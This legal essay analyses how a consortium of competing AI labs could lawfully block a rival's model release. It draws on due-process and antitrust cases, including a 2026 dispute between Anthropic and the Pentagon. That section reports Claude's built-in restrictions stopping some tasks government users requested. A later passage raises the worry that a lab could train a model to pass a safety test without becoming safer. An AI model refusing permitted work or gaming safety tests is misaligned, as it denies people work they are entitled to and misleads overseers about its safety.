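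At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, for example, the FTC told them it could not question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit struck down the Act in 2022. Congress then let the FTC change the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit accepted that this fixed the rulemaking problem, but held in 2024 that the Authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional. The Supreme Court temporarily blocked that ruling in October 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, and later told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research*.

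In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan again reached the same result. The Authority can investigate people, demand their records, search their property and fine them without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine afresh, but by then the investigation is over, and the penalty takes effect immediately unless someone suspends it. The Authority can also sue for an injunction, and the Act gives the FTC no part in that decision. Duncan compared the scheme to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterward, and reasoned that the enthusiasts would be the ones enforcing the law.

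The Sixth Circuit had upheld the Act for a second time in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous panel that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). He relied on the FTC's power to review penalties and to write rules that restrict the Authority's investigations. Duncan replied that the FTC cannot use a rule to take back powers that Congress gave the Authority. His argument is most convincing on injunctions, where the FTC has no role, and weaker on fines, because the FTC can suspend a fine and decide the case itself.

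The conflict was unresolved in the latest reports. In June 2026 the horsemen's association, which had won in the Fifth Circuit, filed a brief (National HBPA, 2026) urging the Supreme Court to take up the Sixth Circuit case. That month, the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled on a third case that the Supreme Court had sent back to it. In September, the Congressional Research Service still described the horseracing litigation as pending.

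Both appeals courts would probably accept a body of AI labs that could only recommend that an agency stop a release. They might well disagree about a body that could stop a release immediately, subject to later agency review.

The horsemen also argued that the Act denied them due process by putting competitors in charge of them. The Fifth Circuit rejected that claim because the Act bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the board, and the horsemen had not proved that any member had a conflict. A body whose voting members all sell competing models could not defend itself on those grounds.

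Another plaintiff argued that the Authority was part of the government, so its directors had to be appointed as the Constitution requires. The court disagreed, applying *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government. Congress had created Amtrak to serve public goals, and the president appointed most of its board, but the Authority was a Delaware corporation that chose its own directors. If Congress created an AI safety body and the president appointed most of its board, a court would probably treat it like Amtrak, and the body would then owe due process directly.

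### When a private sanction cannot be undone

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) suggests that a government agency must act first when a private body's decision could close a company. In 2022 FINRA, the private regulator of brokers, sanctioned the brokerage firm Alpine and ordered it to stop breaking certain rules. Alpine sued, and while the suit was pending, FINRA concluded that the firm had disobeyed the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it.

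Alpine argued that FINRA had too much power without government supervision if it was private, and that its officers had not been properly appointed if it was part of the government. The D.C. Circuit assumed that FINRA was private and found that Alpine would probably win on part of the first argument. *Challenging FINRA's Authority*, by the law firm WSHB, explains that federal law bars an expelled firm from the securities business. FINRA could therefore close a company before any government official had looked at the case, and Alpine could not get its business back if the SEC later decided that FINRA was wrong.

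The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or Alpine had let the deadline for requesting review pass, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. The possibility that the SEC would suspend the expulsion during an appeal was not enough. But the court let the rest of the fast-track proceeding continue. It did not question FINRA's power to enforce an expulsion after the SEC had upheld it, as Sidley noted in *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). It also did not decide whether FINRA's officers needed a different form of appointment. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the limited injunction in place.

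Blocking one model is milder than expulsion because the lab can still sell its other products. The lab could respond that winning an agency's review months later would help it little. That argument would be stronger for a small company with only one important model.

Alpine's case relied on the limits of private power, not on a right to a hearing from FINRA. Courts have generally held that FINRA and its predecessor are not state actors, so constitutional due process does not bind them, although the Exchange Act requires them to be fair. A body of AI labs with power from Congress might be in the same position. Its decisions would need an agency's approval, and the agency would owe due process to any lab the body restrained, even if the body itself did not.

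That approval would also help the labs claim implied antitrust immunity, which in *Gordon* rested on the SEC's active supervision. But the safest way to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine is to let the agency decide before anything takes effect, and the labs would then be advising a regulator instead of holding a veto. They can already advise a regulator together without violating the Sherman Act.

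### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows what due process can require when the government itself shuts out an AI lab. The Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

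In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received a formal letter on 4 March. It sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and she held that together these harms gave the company an interest that due process protects. Anthropic knew the Department disliked its contract terms, but nobody had told it the factual basis for the designation or let it respond before the ban.

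Lin thought that letting Anthropic respond first could have prevented a mistake. The designation rested on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Department has deployed it. The Department also tested each new model and controlled when to deploy it, so Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The need for secrecy did not justify this either, because the government had put its entire record on the public docket.

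Lin required a modest procedure: unless there is a specific reason for urgency, the government must tell the company what it plans to do, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and let the company answer, at least in writing. She took that standard from earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, including one that month about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Hesai won on procedure, but the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Lin gave Anthropic more relief because she also found that the government had punished the company for its speech and exceeded the government's legal powers.

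Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in the case under the other statute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That law requires notice and a chance to respond before an agency head decides, but lets him delay both when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then giving it a fair chance to object.

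The judges also saw the risk differently. Lin concentrated on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Katsas emphasized the restrictions Anthropic builds in before delivery, which had stopped Claude from doing some tasks that government users requested. He also pointed to a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the Department to use Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed.

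On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

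## May competitors judge a competitor?

The people who best understand a frontier model mostly work for frontier labs. They have built similar systems and can often tell a real danger from a badly designed test. But their employers gain when a rival's release is delayed. If one of five labs has a model that would take $200 million in sales from the other four over three months, blocking it for those three months saves each of them an average of $50 million in sales.

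American law allows competitors to judge one another, and doctors and brokers routinely do. But a body that lets them do so takes on legal risks, and the cases show which arrangements increase those risks.

### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its competitor Hydrolevel sold one with a short time delay, so that surging water would not shut the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel.

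John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter to the society, whose staff passed it to Hardin as usual. Hardin answered it himself, which he could do without consulting the subcommittee by treating the reply as "unofficial". A staff member signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on the society's stationery.

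Hardin wrote that a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. His reasoning was faulty because a device placed high enough in the boiler could allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer. By the time the society considered Hydrolevel's complaint, James was chairman of the subcommittee. The society conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After a newspaper reported the dispute in 1974, the society investigated and decided that its officials had behaved properly. It did not discover that James had helped draft the original letter, a fact he disclosed in testimony to a Senate subcommittee the next year.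 Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold for salvage everything it owned except the lawsuit.

In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable under the Sherman Act because Hardin had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe he spoke for the society. It did not matter that he was a volunteer or that the society gained nothing from the letter. Justice Blackmun reasoned that only the society could supervise all its volunteers, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason not to supervise them.

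Justice Powell, dissenting with two others, thought the society could not protect itself from a disloyal volunteer. It received at least 20,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and might stop answering them. He also found the result unfair. McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000, while the trial court had ordered the society to pay about $7.5 million. The appeals court found that award excessive and sent it back for recalculation.

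A body of AI labs would run the same risk if one member's engineer wrote a letter in the body's name calling a rival's model unsafe. The rival could sue the body even if the other labs in it knew nothing about the letter. But the Court said the case did not involve a good-faith reading of the code "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations", so an honest warning about a dangerous model might be treated differently.

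After the dispute, the society began publishing the written questions it received about its codes, along with its answers. This practice would have made Hardin's mistake easier to catch, but it might not have exposed his link to the letter, which carried neither his name nor James's.

### Golfers who judged golfers

Jane Blalock was the leading money-earner on the women's professional golf tour when officials accused her of cheating in May 1972, according to Sports Illustrated's *Keeping a Close Eye on the Ball* (1972). Observers at a tournament in Louisville claimed she had illegally moved her ball. The executive board of the Ladies Professional Golf Association, made up of five players who competed with her for prize money, disqualified her from the tournament, fined her $500 and put her on probation.

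Two of the five then reported that Blalock had said things they took as admissions. The board met again without her, but with two more of her competitors in the room, and voted to suspend her for a year. One member voted by telephone after the others explained the case to her. Two days later, the board met with Blalock, talked with her at length, and told her she was suspended.

In *Blalock v. Ladies Professional Golf Association* (1973), a federal judge in Georgia held that Blalock's suspension was a group boycott and illegal per se, without considering whether she had cheated. The suspension would have kept her out of professional golf altogether, because the association also barred members from playing for prize money elsewhere without permission. The judge emphasized that the five players who suspended her had "completely unfettered, subjective discretion" and stood to gain financially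 from her absence. He refused to read *Silver* as letting a private association justify a boycott by its own rules, as Judge Ferguson had in *Denver Rockets*.

The men's association had won a similar case in *Deesen v. the Professional Golfers' Association of America* (1966). Herbert Deesen won $240.35 in tournaments between 1952 and 1958, when the association dropped him and 56 other players from its approved list. The association had to limit entries because only about 150 golfers could play a course in a day. Deesen put his case to the tournament committee and later played test rounds, in which he averaged more than 78 strokes. The Ninth Circuit held that the association had acted reasonably. The court noted that he could still enter tournaments if he took a job teaching at a golf club.

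The judge in Blalock's case gave three reasons for treating Deesen's differently. Only one member of the committee that dropped Deesen competed with him, Deesen had another way into tournaments, and the committee had applied its standards almost mathematically. The last reason is somewhat exaggerated, since the Ninth Circuit said no exact standard of ability existed. But anyone could check Deesen's scores and winnings, whereas the case against Blalock depended on what a few people said they had seen or heard.

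The four labs would therefore be safer if they applied a numerical limit, published in advance, to every member's models. A vote on whether the fifth lab's model posed "unacceptable risk" would more closely resemble Blalock's suspension. A court might apply the rule of reason to her case today, because *Northwest* narrowed the per se rule in 1985. But the women's association controlled access to the whole market, as the four labs might if they controlled the computing power. The Georgia judge also said his ruling did not cover milder forms of self-policing, so that limit could help a body that only published a critical report.

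### Doctors, dentists and the state

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff worked for a private clinic. In 1973 Patrick turned down a partnership in the clinic and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away rather than to him. They often refused to provide backup coverage for his patients, and criticized him for not having it.

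In 1979 one of the clinic's partners, Gary Boelling, complained about Patrick's care of a patient, and the hospital referred the matter to the state medical board. Another partner chaired the board's investigation and drafted a reprimand, which the board withdrew when Patrick went to court. Two years later, a third partner asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to practice there. Boelling chaired the panel that heard the case. Its members refused to answer questions about whether they were biased, and Patrick resigned before they decided.

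A jury found that the partners had broken antitrust law and awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled to $1.95 million. The Ninth Circuit called the partners' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional" but overturned the award, holding that state-action immunity protected them. This doctrine exempts private parties from federal antitrust law when they restrain competition under a clear state policy and the state actively supervises them. It is separate from the constitutional "state action" question of whether the Constitution binds a private body.

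In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that state officials must have and use the power to overturn particular decisions that conflict with state policy. Oregon's health department could make a hospital adopt a review procedure but could not overturn the reviewers' decisions. The state medical board could take away a doctor's license but could not make a hospital keep the doctor on its staff.

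The Court applied the same requirement to an official agency in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members had to be practicing dentists. After dentists complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors to stop, often warning them that they were committing a crime. State law did not specify that whitening was dentistry. The letters drove the competitors out of the business, and the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the board.

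Six justices held that the board needed active supervision because people working in the market controlled it. The majority worried that the dentists might confuse their own interests with the state's, though it did not accuse them of bad faith. The supervisor must not compete in the same market, must have the power to reject or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance and rule on them. Justice Alito, dissenting with two others, thought the board was immune simply because it was a state agency.

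If California passed a law that let the labs' body stop releases, the four labs would get antitrust immunity only if an official with no stake in the market also examined whether the fifth lab's model was dangerous enough to stop. A fair hearing alone would not be enough. The official would need much of the same expertise as the labs, so state supervision does not remove the problem of finding neutral experts.

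### Money and prior opinions

Due process is stricter about a judge's financial interest than about what the judge already thinks of the case. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the members of the Alabama Board of Optometry all ran their own practices and belonged to the same professional association. The association accused optometrists employed by the company Lee Optical of unprofessional conduct because they were employees. The board was to decide the charges, although it had already sued the company and its optometrists over much the same conduct.

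The trial court thought the board might have prejudged the case. It was also concerned that the board's members might gain customers if Lee's optometrists lost their licenses, because Lee did so much business in Alabama, according to Casebriefs' *Gibson v. Berryhill*. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this financial interest disqualified the board, so it did not need to decide whether the members had prejudged the case.

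Two years later, in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court unanimously held that a Wisconsin medical board could investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his license. Courts presume that officials are honest, so someone who objects to an official both investigating and deciding a case must show that, given ordinary human weakness, the risk of bias or prejudgment is too high to allow. One example the Court gave was an official with a financial interest in the outcome.

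The four labs would probably fail this test if due process applied to them, since each sells a competing model. They could argue that delaying one rival would bring any single lab little extra business. That argument might work in a market with hundreds of firms, but it is weak in a market with five. By contrast, an independent scientist who had tested the model and formed a low opinion of it could probably still vote.

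Courts usually expect less of private bodies. In Maryland, judges ordinarily intervene in a private association's affairs only if it seems to have acted fraudulently, irregularly or arbitrarily, as the state's highest court explained in *Tackney v. United States Naval Academy Alumni Association, Inc.* (2009). Oregon's supreme court has said that a judge reviewing a private hospital's decision should check only that the procedure was reasonable and that some evidence showed a threat to patients. Under either approach, the fifth lab could lose even though competitors had judged it. California courts expect a private body that owes fair procedure to provide an unbiased tribunal, but they have been more tolerant of indirect financial ties than courts applying due process would be.

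### Who could sit on the panel?

The labs could reduce the conflict of interest in several ways, and could combine most of them.

| Safeguard | How it would work for the five labs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A lab with a competing model gives up its vote | All four other labs compete, so nobody may be left to vote |
| Independent members | People with no financial tie to any lab decide | They may know less about the newest models |
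| Jointly chosen panel | The body and the restrained lab each pick one member, who together pick a third | Choosing takes time, and a member may act as an advocate for whoever picked them |
| Separate investigators and judges | The people who tested the model do not vote | It needs more staff, and the judges may still have a financial interest |
| Rivals as witnesses only | Competitors give evidence and answer questions, then leave | They may slant the evidence in ways that outsiders miss |

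Recusals left the PGA Tour, which runs men's professional golf tournaments, with too few votes under its own rules when it banned clubs with U-shaped grooves in 1989. The Tour's board had ten directors: four players, three officers of a golf association and three outside businessmen. The players and officers had ties to club manufacturers and abstained, so only the three outsiders voted for the ban. The rules required votes from a majority of the directors present, including at least three of the players. After the manufacturer of Ping clubs and a group of players sued, all ten directors changed the rules so that three votes were enough, and the outsiders passed the ban again.

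The judge doubted that directors with a conflict of interest could vote for a rule change meant to produce the same result. He suspended the ban in the U.S. District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Preliminary Injunction*, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his order in *Gilder v. PGA Tour, Inc.* (1991). The labs could avoid this problem by deciding in advance who votes when most members have a conflict of interest. If they wait until a dispute begins, the restrained lab can say that its rivals chose the replacement voters to get the result they wanted.

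Independent members with the right knowledge can be hard to find. Someone who recently left a lab may still own its shares, and an academic may never have worked on a model of that size. The 1986 health-care law gives up some expertise by keeping a doctor's direct competitors off the hearing panel. A mixed panel would keep some of the labs' knowledge. The Senior PGA Tour used one with four players, four independent directors and a former PGA president, as described in *Toscano v. PGA Tour*. On a similar panel of AI experts, the four rival labs would need only one outsider's vote for a majority, and the outsiders might defer to them on technical questions.

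Separating investigators from judges would have prevented some of the earlier abuses. Hardin could not have answered his own question, and Boelling could not have chaired a hearing after making a complaint about the same surgeon. But if one rival lab investigates and the other three vote, all four still gain from blocking the product, so separation works better when the judges are independent.

The best arrangement is probably to let rivals give evidence but not vote. The panel would hear from the people who know the most, and the fifth lab could challenge what they said. The panel would also need at least one technical expert of its own, because retired judges might have missed the flaw in Hardin's letter that an independent engineer could have spotted. The labs would need to limit what the rival witnesses learned about the unreleased model.

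The Tour hired an independent expert to test the golf clubs, then gave his data to groups at two universities, which developed their own methods of analysis. Both groups found that U-shaped grooves put more spin on the ball. But the United States Golf Association, which ran separate tests, found a difference too small to justify a ban. Outside experts could similarly measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, but they might still disagree about how much help is too much. If the labs set that limit before anyone knows whose model will exceed it, their commercial interests will influence it less.

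An independent panel would not free the labs from antitrust law, because they would still have agreed among themselves to stop a release whenever the panel told them to. If the panel acted in the industry body's name, the body could also be liable under *Hydrolevel* for a panelist who misused that position to restrain competition.

### Evaluators on the labs' payroll

The labs could let an outside evaluator decide, but they would probably have to pay the evaluator. Courts do not treat payment alone as proof of bias, since the parties to an arbitration usually pay the arbitrator. Courts are more concerned about an evaluator who depends on one side for future work.

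California law treats public and private bodies differently when they choose a decision-maker they might hire again. In *Haas v. County of San Bernardino* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a county had violated due process by choosing a hearing officer whose prospects of more work depended on the county's goodwill. But in *Natarajan v. Dignity Health* (2021), it held that a private hospital's hearing officer was not automatically disqualified merely because the hospital's owner might hire him again. A lab that objected to an evaluator because the industry body might hire them again would therefore have a weaker case than someone who made the same objection to a county's hearing officer.

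The best evidence on paid inspectors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues described an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Their reports were much more accurate, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show which mattered most.

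If the fifth lab chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would probably be too lenient, as the factories' auditors were. A common fund would reduce that pressure, but if all five labs contributed equally, the four rivals would provide 80 percent of the money. An evaluator hoping to keep the contract might then hesitate to clear a model the rivals wanted to stop. But the rivals would also want lenient treatment for their own models later, so it is hard to predict whether the evaluator would be too strict or too lenient.

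Long contracts, fixed fees, random assignment and a ban on dismissing evaluators for their findings would help keep evaluators independent of the labs. But evaluators also need access to unreleased models, which only the labs can give them. If a lab could refuse to work with an evaluator that had ruled against it, the evaluator would still have a reason to please the lab, even if someone else paid its fee.

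## May the body act before a hearing or on secret evidence?

Even an impartial panel needs time to read the test results and hear the lab's answer. If the lab releases its model before the hearing, the panel may act too late to prevent harm. But an interim block (a temporary stop before the full hearing) may cause a lab with a safe model to lose its market lead before it can prove its case.

The leading cases on this problem concern government, so they would bind the body only if its vote were state action. A private body could still use them as a guide.

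### Weighing delay against danger

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968 for anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing. When the government decided to stop his benefits anyway, he sued, arguing that it owed him a hearing first.

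In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled six to two against Eldridge. Justice Lewis Powell explained that a court deciding how much procedure is due should weigh three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the public interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge would receive back pay if he eventually won, but a final decision could take more than a year. His case depended mainly on medical reports, which he could answer in writing after seeing a summary of the evidence. The program paid about 3.7 million people, so a right to a hearing before every cutoff would have been expensive. Powell also gave weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who designed the procedure.

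A blocked lab has a better argument for an early hearing on two of these points. First, nobody would repay it for customers it lost to a rival, though the body could reduce that problem by promising to compensate the lab if the panel later cleared the model. Federal courts usually do something similar when they make a party that wins a preliminary injunction put up money to cover the other side's losses. Second, the cost of hearings is a weak reason to delay one when the body handles only a few disputes a year among very rich companies. The argument for blocking first therefore depends almost entirely on how dangerous the model is.

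That danger depends partly on how the lab releases the model. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them, run the model themselves and try to train away its safeguards. The lab cannot recall the copies, so a hearing a week after release would come too late. If the lab offers the model as an online service, it keeps the weights, can watch for misuse, and can switch the service off.

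Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the fifth lab's model would help someone cause $10 billion in damage, and a ten-day interim block would cost the lab $20 million. The expected loss from letting the lab publish the weights before the hearing would be $100 million, five times the cost of the block. If the lab instead offered the model as an online service, perhaps only a twentieth of the damage would happen in the ten days before the panel could switch it off. The expected loss from waiting for the hearing would then be $5 million, a quarter of the cost of the block.

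On these invented figures, an interim block is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent for published weights or 4 percent for the service. A judge would not decide the case this way, and nobody can estimate such chances precisely. But the body should need much stronger evidence to block a service than the release of weights.

The difference is smaller for some dangers. Someone who obtained working instructions for a pathogen on the first day would still have them after the service was shut down. A shutdown would do more to stop an attack the model was carrying out from the lab's servers. The body could also allow a limited release before the hearing, perhaps only to customers the lab has vetted or with the most worrying feature turned off.

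The body may have good reason not to warn the lab before an interim block, even though the lab could object that it should at least have been warned. A lab that learns on Thursday that its rivals may stop a release on Monday could publish the weights on Friday. Courts have allowed a suspected terrorist group's assets to be frozen without warning for a similar reason, since the group might otherwise move its money. This reasoning supports a rule that neither side changes anything for a few days while the panel hears the lab, but not a block that lasts for months.

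The body also cannot skip a hearing because of urgency caused by its own delay. Judge Rita Lin saw no urgency in the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, partly because the Pentagon had used Claude under the disputed terms for more than a year and planned to take six months to remove it. If the four labs had known about the failed test for three weeks, they would struggle to explain why they could not hear the fifth lab before Thursday's vote.

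### A drugged horse and an indicted banker

In June 1976, a harness horse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York. Two days later, a steward told its trainer, John Barchi, that a urine test had found a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he knew nothing about the drug. The steward still suspended him for 15 days, under a rule that presumed a trainer was at fault unless he showed otherwise.

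The Supreme Court held in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) that New York could suspend Barchi, a horse trainer, before a full hearing. The state had an important interest in honest racing and had shown reasonable grounds (probable cause) to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had at least been careless. An expert's statement about the drug test was enough at that stage, even though nobody had yet challenged it. Barchi had also learned of the test 16 days before the suspension began and had given investigators his side of the story.

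New York still lost *Barry v. Barchi*, because its law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials another 30 days afterward to decide. Barchi, the trainer, could easily have served his whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Supreme Court required a hearing that would begin and finish "without appreciable delay". Four justices, concurring in part, would have required a full hearing either before the suspension or immediately after it began, while the trainer could still avoid serious harm.

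A two-week stop on a model raises the same problem. If the body blocks the fifth lab's model for 14 days and schedules the hearing for day 20, the hearing comes too late to shorten the block. The lab also had less warning than Barchi did, because the other four voted before it could reply.

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait. A federal grand jury charged James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, in December 1986 with making false statements to his bank and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month without a hearing. He had 30 days to request one. The FDIC then had 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide, so he might have waited 90 days after his request for a decision. When he sued, the FDIC had scheduled his hearing for 19 days after his request.

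The justices unanimously upheld the procedure. They said a court judging such a delay should consider how much it harms the suspended person, the government's reasons for it, and how likely the original decision was to be wrong. In Mallen's case, the most important fact was that an independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause. The indictment had also damaged his reputation before the FDIC acted, and hurrying the decision could have led to mistakes that harmed him or the bank's depositors.

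The four labs have no grand jury, and their own vote is a poor substitute because all four gain if the fifth loses sales. An outside evaluator's finding that the model exceeded a published limit would be much better evidence. The Court accepted the word of New York's own testing official in Barchi's case, but that official was not one of Barchi's competitors.

Even with an independent finding, 90 days is probably too long for the labs. A delay that long could use up much of the new model's advantage, and the lab's engineers could often answer a test result within a week. The Supreme Court accepted 90 days in Mallen's case partly because some hearings would involve complicated questions and a lot of evidence. A dispute over one safety test is usually narrower, although the panel may need extra time if someone has to repeat the test.

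A court may leave an interim measure against a lab in place while it considers the case. On 8 April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The court decided the case in September, more than six months after Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter.

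### FINRA's temporary orders

FINRA can stop a brokerage firm's conduct before a disciplinary case is finished by issuing a temporary cease-and-desist order. The SEC first approved this power as a pilot in May 2003, according to a later Federal Register notice. Unlike the suspensions of Barchi and Mallen, the order takes effect only after a short hearing.

FINRA first serves a notice on the firm. Its rules require a hearing within 15 days of that notice and a written decision within ten days after the panel receives the transcript. Hearing officers can extend either period for good reason. If everyone meets the deadlines, the firm should have a decision in about four weeks, while the full disciplinary case continues separately.

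To issue a temporary order, the panel must find that FINRA's enforcement staff are likely to win the full case. A strong case alone is not enough, because the panel must also find that the conduct is likely to cause "significant dissipation or conversion of assets" or other significant harm to investors before the case ends.

Until 2015, FINRA's staff had to prove that the violation had more likely than not occurred, which almost meant trying the whole case in advance. The standard then changed to a likelihood of success. PIABA (2015), an association of lawyers who represent investors, supported the change as a way to protect investors. An SEC notice shows that FINRA reserved the order for a narrow set of violations. The 2015 changes also let FINRA's chief hearing officer choose panelists from everyone eligible for ordinary disciplinary panels, which makes it easier to assemble a panel quickly.

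Since July 2025, FINRA's staff and panels have been able to delay a sanction that would otherwise take effect immediately, giving the firm a short time to ask the SEC to suspend it, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA gives brokers a fighting chance against instant bans*.

FINRA's procedure would suit a dispute over an online service. The body would have to show that the model probably exceeded the agreed limit and that serious harm was likely to occur before the full hearing, and the lab could answer both points first. Four weeks is too long if the lab is about to publish weights, unless the rules keep the weights offline until the panel decides. A shorter timetable should be possible, since the *Silver* majority thought even a stock exchange could hold a hearing quickly enough in an emergency. In the most extreme cases, the labs could copy the rule that lets a hospital suspend a doctor immediately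 when a patient is in imminent danger.

### Evidence the lab cannot see

Some evidence may be too sensitive to share freely. A report on the fifth lab's model might include instructions for making a pathogen, trade secrets from another lab, or details that identify the employee who reported the problem.

The danger of the model's answers is a weak reason to hide them from the fifth lab's safety staff, because the lab already has the model. The body has a better reason to withhold the test questions, because the lab could use them to train its next model to pass the test without making it safer. The body also has good reason to withhold results from other labs' unreleased models.

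The best-known decision on secret evidence against a company concerns Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In March 2012 Ralls bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, one inside restricted Navy airspace and the others within seven miles of it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal officials that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. In September President Obama told Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days.

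Ralls had sent CFIUS a 25-page explanation of the purchase, answered questions and given a presentation. But the government had not shown Ralls the evidence or explained exactly what the worry was. This mattered because other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the same airspace. If Ralls had known why the government thought Ralls's projects were different, it could have answered that point.

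In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. Before the president prohibited the company's purchase, the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government could withhold classified evidence, but national security did not excuse it from sharing the rest. The judges did not know whether a response would have changed the president's mind, but Ralls did not have to prove that it would have.

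Henderson also rejected the argument that Ralls had taken the risk of a presidential order by completing the purchase without asking for approval first. The government could not avoid due process just by warning people that it might take their property later. A blocked lab could make the same argument about a veto it knew of when it joined the body, but the argument would be weaker because the lab agreed to the veto by contract.

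After the ruling, the government gave Ralls a large amount of unclassified material and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Much of the evidence apparently did not need to be kept from Ralls. Mondaq also pointed out that Ralls had already completed its purchase, whereas most companies seek approval first, so it was less certain what CFIUS would owe those companies. Similarly, a lab whose model is already on sale might have a stronger claim than one that has not released its model.

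The exception for classified evidence would rarely help the four labs. Classification is a government system, so a private body cannot classify a document because it considers the contents dangerous. If a government laboratory tested the model, some of the results might be classified. Most of the labs' representatives might then be unable to see them either, and would have to vote based on what the government told them.

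### Summaries, outside lawyers and closed doors

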